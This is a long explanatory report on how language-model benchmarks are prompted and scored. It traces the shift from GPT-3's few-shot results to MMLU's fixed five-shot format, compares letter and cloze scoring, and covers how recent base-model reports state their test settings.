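With 15 examples in this form, accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4%. With a single example it fell to 72.5%, perhaps, the GPT-3 paper suggests, because the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The smallest model did worse even with 15 examples, dropping from 42.7% zero-shot to 22.0%.

The zero-shot test had no blanks, so the 10-point gain reflects both the blanks and the solved examples. A table elsewhere in the paper helps separate their effects, at least roughly. It lists a score of 77.8% for a version of LAMBADA without blanks, apparently also run with solved examples, which is hardly better than the score with no examples. Most of the improvement seems to have come from using blanks and examples together, because the blank marks a place for one word and the examples show the model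 how to fill it.

On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the examples made almost no difference. Cloze scoring may be part of the reason, since it considers only the listed options and the model can't lose points by answering in the wrong form. Brown and colleagues describe the overall results on commonsense questions as mixed.

Some of the test material had been in GPT-3's training data. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove it, but a bug left part of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore rescored each benchmark using only questions that shared no long run of words with the training data. The TriviaQA score rose from 71.2% to 71.3%. They found 132 of the 273 Winograd puzzles in the training data and marked the Winograd scores with an asterisk, although accuracy on the clean puzzles was only 2.6% lower.

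### SuperGLUE with 32 examples

The paper used SuperGLUE to compare GPT-3 directly with fine-tuned models. GPT-3's prompt contained 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, which has about 350 million parameters, was fine-tuned on the full training sets, about 125,000 examples in all. The scores below are test-set accuracies, except for the average, which also includes other metrics.

| Task | GPT-3, 32 examples | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Best fine-tuned system |
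|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
| ReCoRD | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| SuperGLUE average | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3's average score was slightly above BERT-Large's and far below the best system's. On the development set, it needed fewer than eight examples per task to outperform BERT-Large. This was remarkable for a model whose weights were unchanged, though GPT-3 was about 500 times larger than BERT-Large.

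GPT-3's scores on the individual tasks varied widely around the average. It came close to the best system on COPA and ReCoRD, where the prompts presented the task as text to continue. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings for WiC, and none worked well. They found GPT-3 similarly weak on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. One explanation they offer is that GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides of each position.

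Without examples, GPT-3 scored 0.00% on WiC. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would score about 50%, so the model must have been writing something else. With 32 examples, its score rose to about 50%. The examples apparently taught the model to give one of the permitted answers but not how to choose between them.

### Arithmetic in a single step

Brown and colleagues also wrote tasks of their own, partly to find out whether a model could do something it was unlikely to have met in training. Ten of these were arithmetic tests with 2,000 random problems each, and the model had to generate exactly the right number. These are the few-shot results:

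| Problem type | Accuracy with 50 examples |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

Memorisation can't explain much of GPT-3's success at arithmetic. A search of the training data for the three-digit problems found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation. The smaller 13-billion-parameter model did much worse, getting only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% of everything else.

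GPT-3's low score on two-digit multiplication, 29.2%, is partly due to the prompt format. To multiply 95 by 45, most people would write down 95 × 40 = 3,800 and 95 × 5 = 475, then add them to get 4,275. In the prompt, every solved example goes straight from the question to the product. A model that follows this pattern has to give the leading digits first, even though carrying works from right to left. The score is therefore the share of products that GPT-3 could find without writing down any working. Brown and colleagues call two-digit multiplication "especially computationally intensive", but they didn't test whether examples with written working would help. Later researchers did test this, with models from the same family.

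Five word puzzles gave the strongest evidence that GPT-3 was learning something new from the prompt. One was to remove stray punctuation and spaces from between the letters of a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". GPT-3 managed this 8.3% of the time with no examples, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues argue that the model seems to learn such tasks at test time, since they are too artificial to be common in ordinary text. In another puzzle, GPT-3 had to reverse a word spelled backwards, and it succeeded less than 1% of the time even with 100 examples.

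### Which setting is fair to compare with people?

Brown and colleagues emphasised the few-shot scores most, because many of them came close to those of fine-tuned systems. But they also wrote that one-shot, or sometimes zero-shot, results "seem like the fairest comparisons to human performance". People who hire crowdworkers usually show them one worked example rather than dozens. Brown and colleagues added that zero-shot tests can be "unfairly hard", even for people. For instance, a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash leaves unclear what the table should contain.

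The number of examples in the prompt can determine whether a model scores higher than people. Brown and colleagues collected 374 analogy questions of a kind that used to appear in the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each asks which of five word pairs has the same relationship as a given pair, and college applicants averaged 57%. GPT-3 scored below that average zero-shot (53.7%), but above it one-shot (59.1%) and with 20 examples (65.2%). The comparisons are not exact, because applicants could weigh all five pairs against each other, while the prompt for GPT-3 stopped at a phrase such as "lull is to trust as" and the program scored each pair separately.

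## How did MMLU turn few-shot prompting into a fixed five-shot test?

In September 2020, four months after the GPT-3 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues had chosen the solved examples, their number and the scoring method separately for each dataset. MMLU instead supplied five fixed examples for each subject, one prompt format and one rule for reading off the answer.

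### Exam questions from 57 subjects

Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, described its origins in a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He had been building a test of ethical understanding, and models were starting to do well on it. He wanted a harder test, so he collected questions on tort and criminal law, which were difficult for models, and then added almost any other exam that people take. "We copy and pasted lots of data for a month," he recalled.

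Graduate and undergraduate students did the collecting, from free sources online. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination (an American admissions test for graduate school) and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Some subjects appear at more than one level, such as high-school and professional psychology. The questions fall into three parts:

| Part | Questions | Purpose |
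|---|---|---|
| Development | 285, or 5 per subject | Solved examples for the prompt |
| Validation | 1,543 | Choosing settings |
| Test | 14,080, at least 100 per subject | The reported score |

The questions differ greatly in how much work they take. One asks when in pregnancy morning sickness is typically a problem, which only requires knowing that it is the first trimester. A college biology question says that 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive allele (a gene variant that causes the disease only in people with two copies) and asks what share of people carry a single copy. To solve it, one takes the square root of 1/400 to get the allele's frequency, 1/20, subtracts that from 1 to get the other allele's frequency, 19/20, and then calculates the share of carriers as 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400. The model has to answer both questions with one letter.

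### Why it had no training set and no written answers

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text. Models had reached human level on GLUE and SuperGLUE about a year after each was released, and were approaching it on tests of common sense, which covered abilities that "almost every child has". Models were also being trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but hardly any benchmark covered the specialised subjects in them.

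A large training set would have defeated this purpose, because a model could then learn a subject from the benchmark itself. It could also learn spurious cues, the accidental patterns that Brown and colleagues had also wanted to avoid. The MMLU paper argues that people learn a subject mostly by reading and listening, and only a little from practice tests. Some subjects have few practice tests anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues counted fewer than 5,000 available questions for the American multistate bar exam, whereas one legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes.

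"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" reports little success with the older approach, fine-tuning, on law. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions, RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored 32.8% on the professional law questions, where guessing gives 25%. Training it first on 1.6 million summaries of court cases raised the score to 36.1%. Omitting training sets also made it practical to cover 57 subjects, since each needed only a few examples and enough questions for a test.

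Hendrycks and colleagues made MMLU multiple choice so that they could score it by counting correct answers. Some researchers at the time thought the future of evaluation lay in text that models write themselves, but Hendrycks and colleagues replied that such text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric.

This convenience had a drawback, as the paper's sample law question shows. The paper describes legal understanding as including the ability to give answers with stipulations and explanations. In the question, an explosive charge buried in a driveway injures a salesman who has ignored a warning sign, and the model has to decide whether he can recover damages. The options begin with phrases such as "Yes, unless" and "No, because", so the model only has to choose among stipulations and explanations that the exam's writer has already supplied.

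According to Hendrycks's interview, many language researchers disliked the test at first because they expected it to reward memorising the internet over understanding language. Since the questions came from websites, GPT-3 might have memorised some of them together with their answers. If so, the model should find those questions easy to predict word by word and also answer them correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for this and found that GPT-3 tended to score lower in subjects whose questions it found more predictable. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation, but a comparison of whole subjects could easily miss a few memorised questions.

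### The template and the choice of a letter

The template for a five-shot prompt looks like this, with square brackets marking the parts that change:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about [subject].

[Development question 1]
(A) [option] (B) [option] (C) [option] (D) [option]
Answer: [correct letter]

[Development questions 2 to 5, in the same form]

[Test question]
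(A) [option] (B) [option] (C) [option] (D) [option]
Answer:
```

The zero-shot version keeps the opening line and leaves out the five solved questions. Both versions end with "Answer:", and the program then applies letter scoring, taking the most probable of the four letters as the prediction.

The paper illustrates the template with a high-school mathematics question about three made-up units. Four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the model has to convert 42 baps into daps. GPT-3 answered C, which is correct because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps. It may have done both conversions in a single run, or it may have been right by chance, which happens one time in four.

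Letter probabilities also show how confident the model is, which a written letter alone doesn't. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. The right answer is 46. Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy. The two differed by up to 24 percentage points without examples and up to 14 with them.

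Even in the original MMLU results, the models' scores didn't all come from the same procedure. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on existing question-answering datasets, writes its answers as text. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore counted its answer as the option that shared the most tokens with that text.

### Why the five examples were easy to copy

Reproducing a score from the GPT-3 paper exactly requires the value of K and a record of every random draw of examples, while reproducing an MMLU score requires only the development file. All MMLU test questions in a subject follow the same five examples, so the whole test uses 57 sets of examples, one for each subject.

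The fixed set also removed one way to raise a score with extra labelled data. A group that follows the MMLU procedure doesn't choose K, and "5-shot" means the model was given five labelled examples from the subject.

Five examples are also few enough to fit in GPT-3's context window. Some of the history questions quote a passage of around 200 words, and a prompt with five of these as examples, plus the test question, can take up most of the window. This may be why the paper specifies "up to 5" examples.

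The drawback of a fixed set is that a flaw in it, such as an ambiguous example or several B answers in a row, affects every question in the subject for every model, and repeating the test won't reveal the problem. When examples are drawn at random for each question, such flaws affect only a few questions and roughly average out.

Hendrycks and colleagues published the test, its answers and their evaluation code, so any group could compute its own MMLU score. This had not been possible with SuperGLUE, whose answers were private. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the dataset, *hendrycks test*, still lists each subject's five development questions separately.

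Later tests copied MMLU's five-shot prompt. *TurkishMMLU* (2024), a test based on Turkish high-school subjects, set aside 25 development questions per subject but put only five in the prompt, because of limits on context length and computing budget. The five have different correct answers, so that the examples don't favour one letter. The *MMLU* page for Inspect, the British government's evaluation software, describes a five-shot prompt that uses the original development questions but presents them as a chat.

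### The first results

In the first version of the paper, only GPT-3 did much better than chance without fine-tuning. The UnifiedQA and expert figures below come from the later, published version, and all scores are percentages.

| Model | How it was prepared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25.0 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | Few-shot prompt | 24.8 |
| Three smaller GPT-3 models | Five-shot prompt | 24.9 to 26.0 |
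| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Zero-shot prompt | about 37.7 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Five-shot prompt | 43.9 |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion parameters | Fine-tuned on other question sets | 48.9 |
| Experts | Estimate | 89.8 |

Random guessing could account for almost 19 points of GPT-3's 43.9% score. A model that could answer about 25% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would be expected to score about the same. This is only a rough estimate, because real models can also rule out some options.

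The expert figure combines separate estimates for each subject, so it doesn't describe any one person. Hendrycks explained in The Cognitive Revolution interview that his team estimated what someone at the 95th percentile of test-takers would score in each subject. Ordinary crowdworkers scored around 30% to 40%.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the results as a sign that ability on the test appeared suddenly with size, because they described models of up to 13 billion parameters as scoring at chance. Those sizes are probably wrong. OpenAI sold access to its models under names such as Curie without stating their sizes, and Hendrycks and colleagues took Curie to be the 13-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI's *gpt3 model sizes* compares each model's scores on other benchmarks with those in the GPT-3 paper, and Curie closely matches the version with 6.7 billion. For example, it got 68.5% on HellaSwag,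 where the GPT-3 paper reports 67.4% for 6.7 billion parameters and 70.9% for 13 billion. OpenAI's own list, quoted in the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, also gives 6.7 billion. If so, the model that scored 43.9% was 26 times the size of the largest one that scored at chance, twice the ratio the paper implies, and scores may have risen gradually between those sizes.

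Chance-level scores also don't prove that the smaller models knew nothing. UnifiedQA is T5 with further training on questions from other datasets. At the same size, T5 with a few-shot prompt scored 24.8% and UnifiedQA scored 48.9%. The extra training may have taught some facts, but it is unlikely to have taught professional accounting or virology. Most of the gap more likely arose because the training taught the model how to answer questions, which the few examples in the prompt had failed to do.

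GPT-3 shows a similar gap. The results table on Hendrycks and colleagues' code page lists a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters at 43.2%. It is unclear which of the smaller GPT-3 models this was, but none of them had scored above 26.0% with five-shot prompting. Fine-tuning raised its score almost to the five-shot score of a model 26 times its size.

### Stating the order of operations without applying it

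GPT-3's five-shot accuracy ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Nine of its ten lowest scores were in scientific or technical subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that college mathematics questions "often require chains of reasoning and abstract knowledge".

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" remarks on the odd order in which GPT-3 seemed to have learned things. GPT-3 scored 47.4% in college medicine and 35.0% in college mathematics, but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics. The gap between medicine and elementary mathematics is large. The gap between the two mathematics subjects is less certain, because a score of 35% on 100 questions, the minimum for a subject, has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

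To find out why GPT-3 did badly at elementary mathematics, they gave it two short prompts. The first began a sentence about the order of operations, the rule for which part of a calculation to do first, which American schools teach with the acronym PEMDAS. GPT-3 correctly continued with parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition and subtraction. The second prompt was a sum:

```
(1 + 1) × 2 =
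```

GPT-3 answered 3, which is the result of ignoring the brackets and multiplying first. The right answer is 4. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had learned about the rule but not how to apply it. They suggested that it picks up declarative knowledge, such as facts and definitions, more readily than procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do something.

This is a reasonable reading of the sum, which is so short that lack of space for working seems unlikely to explain the failure. But it is based on one completion of one prompt, and the explanation is much less certain for longer problems. On the carrier question from college biology, a student would write down 1/20, then 19/20, then multiply. Under letter scoring, the model has to produce the letter directly from the question, without writing down intermediate results. If it picks 19/400, one of the wrong options,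 it may be unable to apply the method, it may have applied the method but dropped the factor of 2, or it may have guessed. All three produce the same letter, so the score doesn't show which one happened.

In the GPT-3 paper's arithmetic tests, GPT-3 was perfect at adding two-digit numbers but failed most sums that combined three one-digit numbers. Each step in such a sum is easy, so much of the difficulty must have come from combining them. The model may have been unable to apply the order of operations, or it may have needed to write down the first result before using it. *A Hybrid System for Systematic Generalization in Simple Arithmetic Problems* (2023) gave a version of GPT-3.5 one solved expression and then a new one such as (((3\*2)-2)+5), and found that this model also couldn't directly output the answers to complex expressions.

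To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to ask the same questions again and let the model write out its working. If the score rose sharply, the model had known the procedure but needed to write out the steps to apply it. If the model wrote down wrong steps, it probably didn't know the procedure. The MMLU paper didn't include this comparison. Its estimate of expert performance came from exams such as Advanced Placement Calculus, in which people can work on paper, so people and models didn't face quite the same test.

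Hendrycks and several of the same colleagues came close to this experiment the following year in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). The weak scores in science and mathematics had led them to collect 12,500 competition problems, each with a full written solution. They proposed that a model could use such solutions as "scratch space", because a few runs of the model might not be enough to reach a difficult answer.

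They tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained on both answers and solutions. It solved 6.9% of the problems when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. They attributed the lower score to a snowball effect, in which an early mistake throws off everything written after it. Asking a small model for a direct answer in 2021 therefore wasn't obviously unfair. They didn't run the same comparison on the largest GPT-3 model. Its prompt contained eight solved problems with only their final answers, because the full solutions took up too much space.

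## Why does the format suit base models?

A base model continues documents, so after five questions that each end in "Answer:" and a letter, the most likely continuation of a sixth "Answer:" is another letter. If the examples work this way, they mainly show the model what an answer looks like, and they should help almost as much when their answers are wrong.

### Solved examples with random answers

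Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran this test. They gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, prompts with 16 solved examples each. The tasks came from 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, although GPT-3 and one other large model did only six of them. Min and colleagues then replaced the label in every example with a random choice from the permitted labels. An invented prompt of this kind, for judging film reviews, might look like this:

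```
Review: A warm and funny film.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The acting is superb.
Sentiment:
```

The first review's label is wrong, and the second's is right only by luck. The model should still continue with "positive".

Random labels in the examples lowered nearly every model's scores by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement that correct examples had given it on multiple choice, but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

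Other changes to the examples did more damage:

| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the permitted set | 0 to 5 points below correct labels |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points below random permitted labels |
| Sentences from an unrelated source as inputs | 3 to 16 points below the dataset's own inputs, in most cases |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About the same as no examples, or worse |

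The figure for random English words applies to the usual scoring method, in which the model predicts the answer from the question. The model then has to produce the label, so it helps to have seen the possible labels.

Four examples were enough for a clear gain, and going beyond eight added little. Min and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up the format and the range of labels from a handful of examples, but would need far more to learn which label belongs to which input. This fits the practice of using about five examples.

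They conclude more broadly that the model has mostly acquired the ability in pretraining, for instance by associating favourable reviews with the word "positive", and that the examples bring it out. This is an advantage for MMLU, which tests what a model learned in pretraining. But examples may not help when pretraining hasn't supplied the ability, which looks like the case for GPT-3's chance-level result on WiC, the word-sense task.

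The finding has limits. In the multiple-choice tasks, the "labels" were the texts of the options, such as "Bolts" or "Screws", so the study did not directly test prompts that end in a letter. Some losses were also much larger than the averages, including one of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial phrases. Min and colleagues cite later work by Kim and colleagues in which reversing the labels, instead of randomising them, substantially lowered classification scores. Performance on artificial tasks, such as the GPT-3 paper's word puzzles, may depend much more on correct examples.

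### Knowing the form of an answer without knowing the answer

Giving examples and listing the options in the prompt makes a model more likely to produce one of the permitted answers. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that whether this also raises accuracy depends on the model.

One study tested three base models and three tuned ones on 1,140 MMLU questions, 20 from each subject, and on two smaller sets. The prompt contained the question alone, the question with its options listed in a sentence, or the question with lettered options. For each prompt, the study added up the probabilities the model gave to all the options. With lettered options and one solved example, the total was close to 100% for every model.

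They also separated the effects of the options and the question, using MMLU prompts without solved examples. Showing a model the options without the question raised the total probability it assigned to them from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that total by only about 3 points but raised accuracy by about 12, because the model needed the question to identify the right option.

To compare the two quantities directly, Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the prompt format and the number of examples for each model and computed a rank correlation. A value of 1 means that prompts with more probability on the options always had higher accuracy, and −1 means that they always had lower accuracy. These are the results for MMLU:

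| Model | Type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | Base | −0.84 |
| OPT 30B | Base | −0.84 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | Base | 0.45 |
| GPT-3 Davinci Instruct Beta | Instruction-tuned | 0.47 |
| GPT-3 Text Davinci 003 | Further tuned | 0.98 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | Instruction-tuned | 1.00 |

Curie and OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, did best when the prompt contained only the question, the format closest to ordinary text. When the prompt included lettered options, they were almost certain to produce a letter, but often the wrong one. This is probably the same difficulty with matching letters to options that Robinson and colleagues had found.

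Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend lettered options only for instruction-tuned models. For base models, they recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and correcting the probabilities for how common each answer is. Most groups instead gave base models lettered options on MMLU from the start.

The advice suits the study's base models better than it suits later ones, as the Llama 3 results below show. Even within the study, tuning doesn't fully explain the pattern. Davinci (base) and Davinci Instruct Beta (tuned) are about the same size, and their correlations on MMLU are nearly identical.

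The study also gives a rule for when probability outside the listed options could change the result. Some of that probability may belong to other wordings of an option, as Holtzman and colleagues had argued, but the answer stays the same if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.55 and the second 0.35, leaving 0.10 for all other text. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to other wordings of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45. The invented planet question at the start of this report fails this test because its four letters left 0.40 for other tokens, and B led C by only 0.15.

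### The cost of one letter

Letter scoring takes little compute because it needs only one run of the model per question. Gu and colleagues count 14,042 MMLU test questions, slightly fewer than the MMLU paper reports. If each five-shot prompt were 700 tokens long, letter scoring would process about 9.8 million tokens in total. Letting the model write 200 tokens per question would add about 2.8 million more, which it would have to generate one at a time within each answer.

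| | Reading one letter | Writing 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per question | 1 | 200 |
| Runs for the whole test | 14,042 | 2,808,400 |
| Tokens processed | 9.8 million | 12.6 million |

Writing a 200-token answer instead of a one-token answer takes 200 times as many runs of the model but only 28% more tokens in total, because the model has to process the 700-token prompt either way. The increase in time falls somewhere between these figures, because the model can process the whole prompt in one run but writes only one token per run, and each run has to read the model's weights from memory again.

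Testers shorten the test by processing many questions together. Suppose they process 64 at a time, the run on the prompts takes 2 seconds and each later run takes 0.05 seconds. The test then takes about 7 minutes with letter scoring and about 44 minutes if the model writes 200 tokens per answer. The actual ratio between these times depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the answers. Cloze scoring, with a separate run for each option, would take about 56,168 runs.

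A sixfold difference would hardly matter for a single test of a finished model, but it adds up when developers test a model repeatedly during training and test many small models to decide how to train the large one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes both practices for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. When the developers tested base models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, they had the model write eight solutions to each problem, of up to 512 tokens each. That is as many as 4,096 tokens per problem, compared with one letter per MMLU question. They limited the number of solutions so that every test of a 7-billion-parameter model would finish within 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Later, when they trained the model to reason at length, testing took up a larger share of their computing time, partly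 because the answers were long.

### No answer to find in the text

Letter scoring also spares testers from finding the answer in what a model writes. This was easy with fine-tuned models. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned version of T5, wrote one of the listed options on 99.4% of questions in one science test. A base model has had no such training, so its written answers are harder to grade.

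The *Olmo 3* results show how much this can matter. Ettinger and colleagues were concerned that lists of accepted answers are often incomplete, so they turned five short-answer tests into multiple-choice versions. They kept the original questions and had a language model write the wrong options. One of the five was CoQA, the set of conversations about a passage. These are some of the scores for base models:

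| Base model | CoQA, written answers | CoQA, letter scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 74.1 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9 | 95.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4 | 95.8 |

The four models score within 2 points of each other when they answer with a letter, but more than 60 points apart when they write out the answer. Multiple choice should raise scores somewhat, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one and guessing earns about 25%. But Gemma 3 27B scored 95.8% with letters and only 12.4% with written answers, and poor understanding of the passages can hardly explain a gap that large. Most of its low score probably comes from the form of its answers.

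Having models answer with a letter can also hide a real difference between them, since it doesn't test whether they can write usable short answers. Whether a lettered or written test is more useful depends on the purpose. Developers of a base model usually plan to train it further, and that training can teach the form of an answer fairly easily, so at this stage they tend to care more about what the model knows.

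### Letters come late in training

Short multiple-choice tests are also useful before a model can solve mathematical problems or write working programs. Gu and colleagues give this as one reason for using them in OLMES, their proposed standard for testing base models. But they found that letter scoring is also too hard for a model at first.

Researchers tested OLMo-7B-0424, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on MMLU's validation questions repeatedly during its training. Its score with letter scoring stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, while its score with cloze scoring was already above chance. The model could evidently pick out some of the correct answers before it could give them as letters. Later, the letter score rose well above the cloze score, which levelled off.

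A comparison of 15 finished base models showed a similar pattern. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest were close to chance with letters but above it with cloze scoring. At the other end, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring, so it made nearly five times as many errors with cloze scoring. A strong model can compare the options when they are in the prompt, but cloze scoring leaves them out.

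Gu and colleagues therefore test every model with both methods and keep the higher score. These are some of their results for MMLU:

| Base model | MMLU score | Method that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 31.1 | Cloze |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 | Letter |
| OLMo-7B | 40.5 | Cloze |
| Falcon-7B | 42.1 | Cloze |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2 | Letter |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 | Letter |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8 | Letter |

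When letters start to work depends on more than a model's size. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, did better with letters, while Falcon, with 7 billion, did better without them. OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-0424 are the same size but were trained differently, and only the newer one did better with letters. The 400 billion token figure therefore describes one training run, not a general threshold.

The rule can change how large an improvement looks. The Allen Institute announced the newer OLMo model in a blog post as "A 24 point improvement on MMLU", but under OLMES the gain over the older model is about 14 points. The likely reason is that the older model's letter score understated its knowledge, and part of the announced gain came from learning to answer with letters.

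Keeping the higher score is a sensible compromise, but it has drawbacks. Neighbouring rows in a table can show scores from different tests, such as Falcon's cloze score and Llama 2's letter score. Picking the higher of two scores also favours whichever one benefited from chance. This effect is tiny on MMLU, where a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, but could be noticeable on OpenBookQA, whose 500 questions give a standard error of about 2 points. The rule also requires about five runs per question instead of one.

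The extra computation has already led to exceptions. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small base model, generally follows the OLMES rule but uses only letters for its separate MMLU result, to save computation. Its comparison model, OLMo 2 1B, scores 26.9% on MMLU after training on 4 trillion tokens. That model scores 67.5% on HellaSwag, where it chooses an ending for a description, so it has clearly learned a good deal about language. Its MMLU score can't show whether it also knows some of the subject matter.

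Scores this low are also hard to interpret because a model that has learned nothing except to prefer one answer letter can score a little above or below 25%. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) calculates how an untrained model would score on MMLU if it gave every token the same probability. The four letters tie, the widely used evaluation software picks the first option in a tie, and the model scores 22.95% because that is how often the first option is correct.

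### What base-model reports contained in 2025 and 2026

Few-shot prompts with direct answers are still common in reports on base models, alongside tests in which the model writes out its reasoning. *Olmo 3* states the format of each test unusually clearly. The table shows some of its tests, with the 32-billion-parameter base model's score on each.

| Test | Solved examples | Reasoning in the examples? | What counts | Score |
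|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and technology subjects | 5 | No | The most probable letter | 70.8 |
| ARC | 5 | No | The most probable letter | 94.7 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 5 | No | The most probable letter | 53.8 |
| GSM8K | 8 | Yes | The final number | 80.6 |
| MATH | 4 | Yes | The final answer | 43.8 |

Models give only a letter for questions that mostly test knowledge, but write out their working for mathematical problems. However, MMLU's science and technology subjects include mathematics and physics, so models still give only a letter for some problems that need calculation.

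Ettinger and colleagues used cloze scoring for HellaSwag and for WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a word refers to, because the options in both are natural continuations of a text. They dropped BoolQ, the yes-or-no task from SuperGLUE, because models tended to switch between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no" during training. These switches moved the score up and down but had little to do with understanding the passages.

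They also found that a test's format affects which models rank highest. They collected about 23,000 scores from 70 models and grouped together the tests that ranked the models in a similar order. Tests with written short answers produced rankings similar to those from cloze-scored tests, and both differed from the rankings from letter-scored tests. A letter score therefore seems to reflect the format as well as the subject, even among models that score far above chance.

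*Olmo 3* is more explicit than many reports. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) presents a base model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens. With five examples, the model scores 82.58% on MMLU, 83.30% on TriviaQA and 66.02% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options per question. The results table gives the number of examples but doesn't state whether any of them contain reasoning, or whether the multiple-choice scores come from letters or full answers.

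For MMLU and TriviaQA, "5-shot" traditionally means a direct answer, but its meaning is less clear for MMLU-Pro. Olmo 3 32B scores 49.7% on MMLU-Pro with letter scoring. The Trinity model is far larger and might score 16 points higher under the same conditions, but written reasoning could account for part of the gap.

Sirovatka and colleagues probably used cloze scoring, at least for ARC-Challenge. The model scores 65.44% without examples, close to the 69.0% that Llama 3 70B got with cloze scoring. That would be surprisingly low for letter scoring, since Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model, reached 93.7% with letters. A reader who compared 65.44% with 93.7% would conclude that the newer model was much worse at school science.

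*Olmo 3* avoids this confusion by adding "MC" to the names of letter-scored tests and "RC" to those of cloze-scored ones. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a related model with a different internal design, uses the same labels. In its comparison, xLSTM scores 46.7% on ARC with letters, while the next lowest model scores 82.6%. On HellaSwag, with cloze scoring, xLSTM scores 61.1% and the next lowest 77.7%. Because the labels show the format, a reader can consider whether the letters caused the larger gap on ARC, though these scores don't prove it because the two tests also differ in content.

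### Bits-per-byte

Accuracy can stay at chance for a long time while a model is improving. Developers of small models therefore also use bits-per-byte, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. *Parameter Golf* (2026) defines it as the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. A lower value means a better prediction. The measure needs neither answer options nor a generated answer.

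*Signal and Noise* (2025) applies the measure to benchmarks by computing it on the correct answer alone:

bits-per-byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | prompt) ÷ number of bytes in the answer

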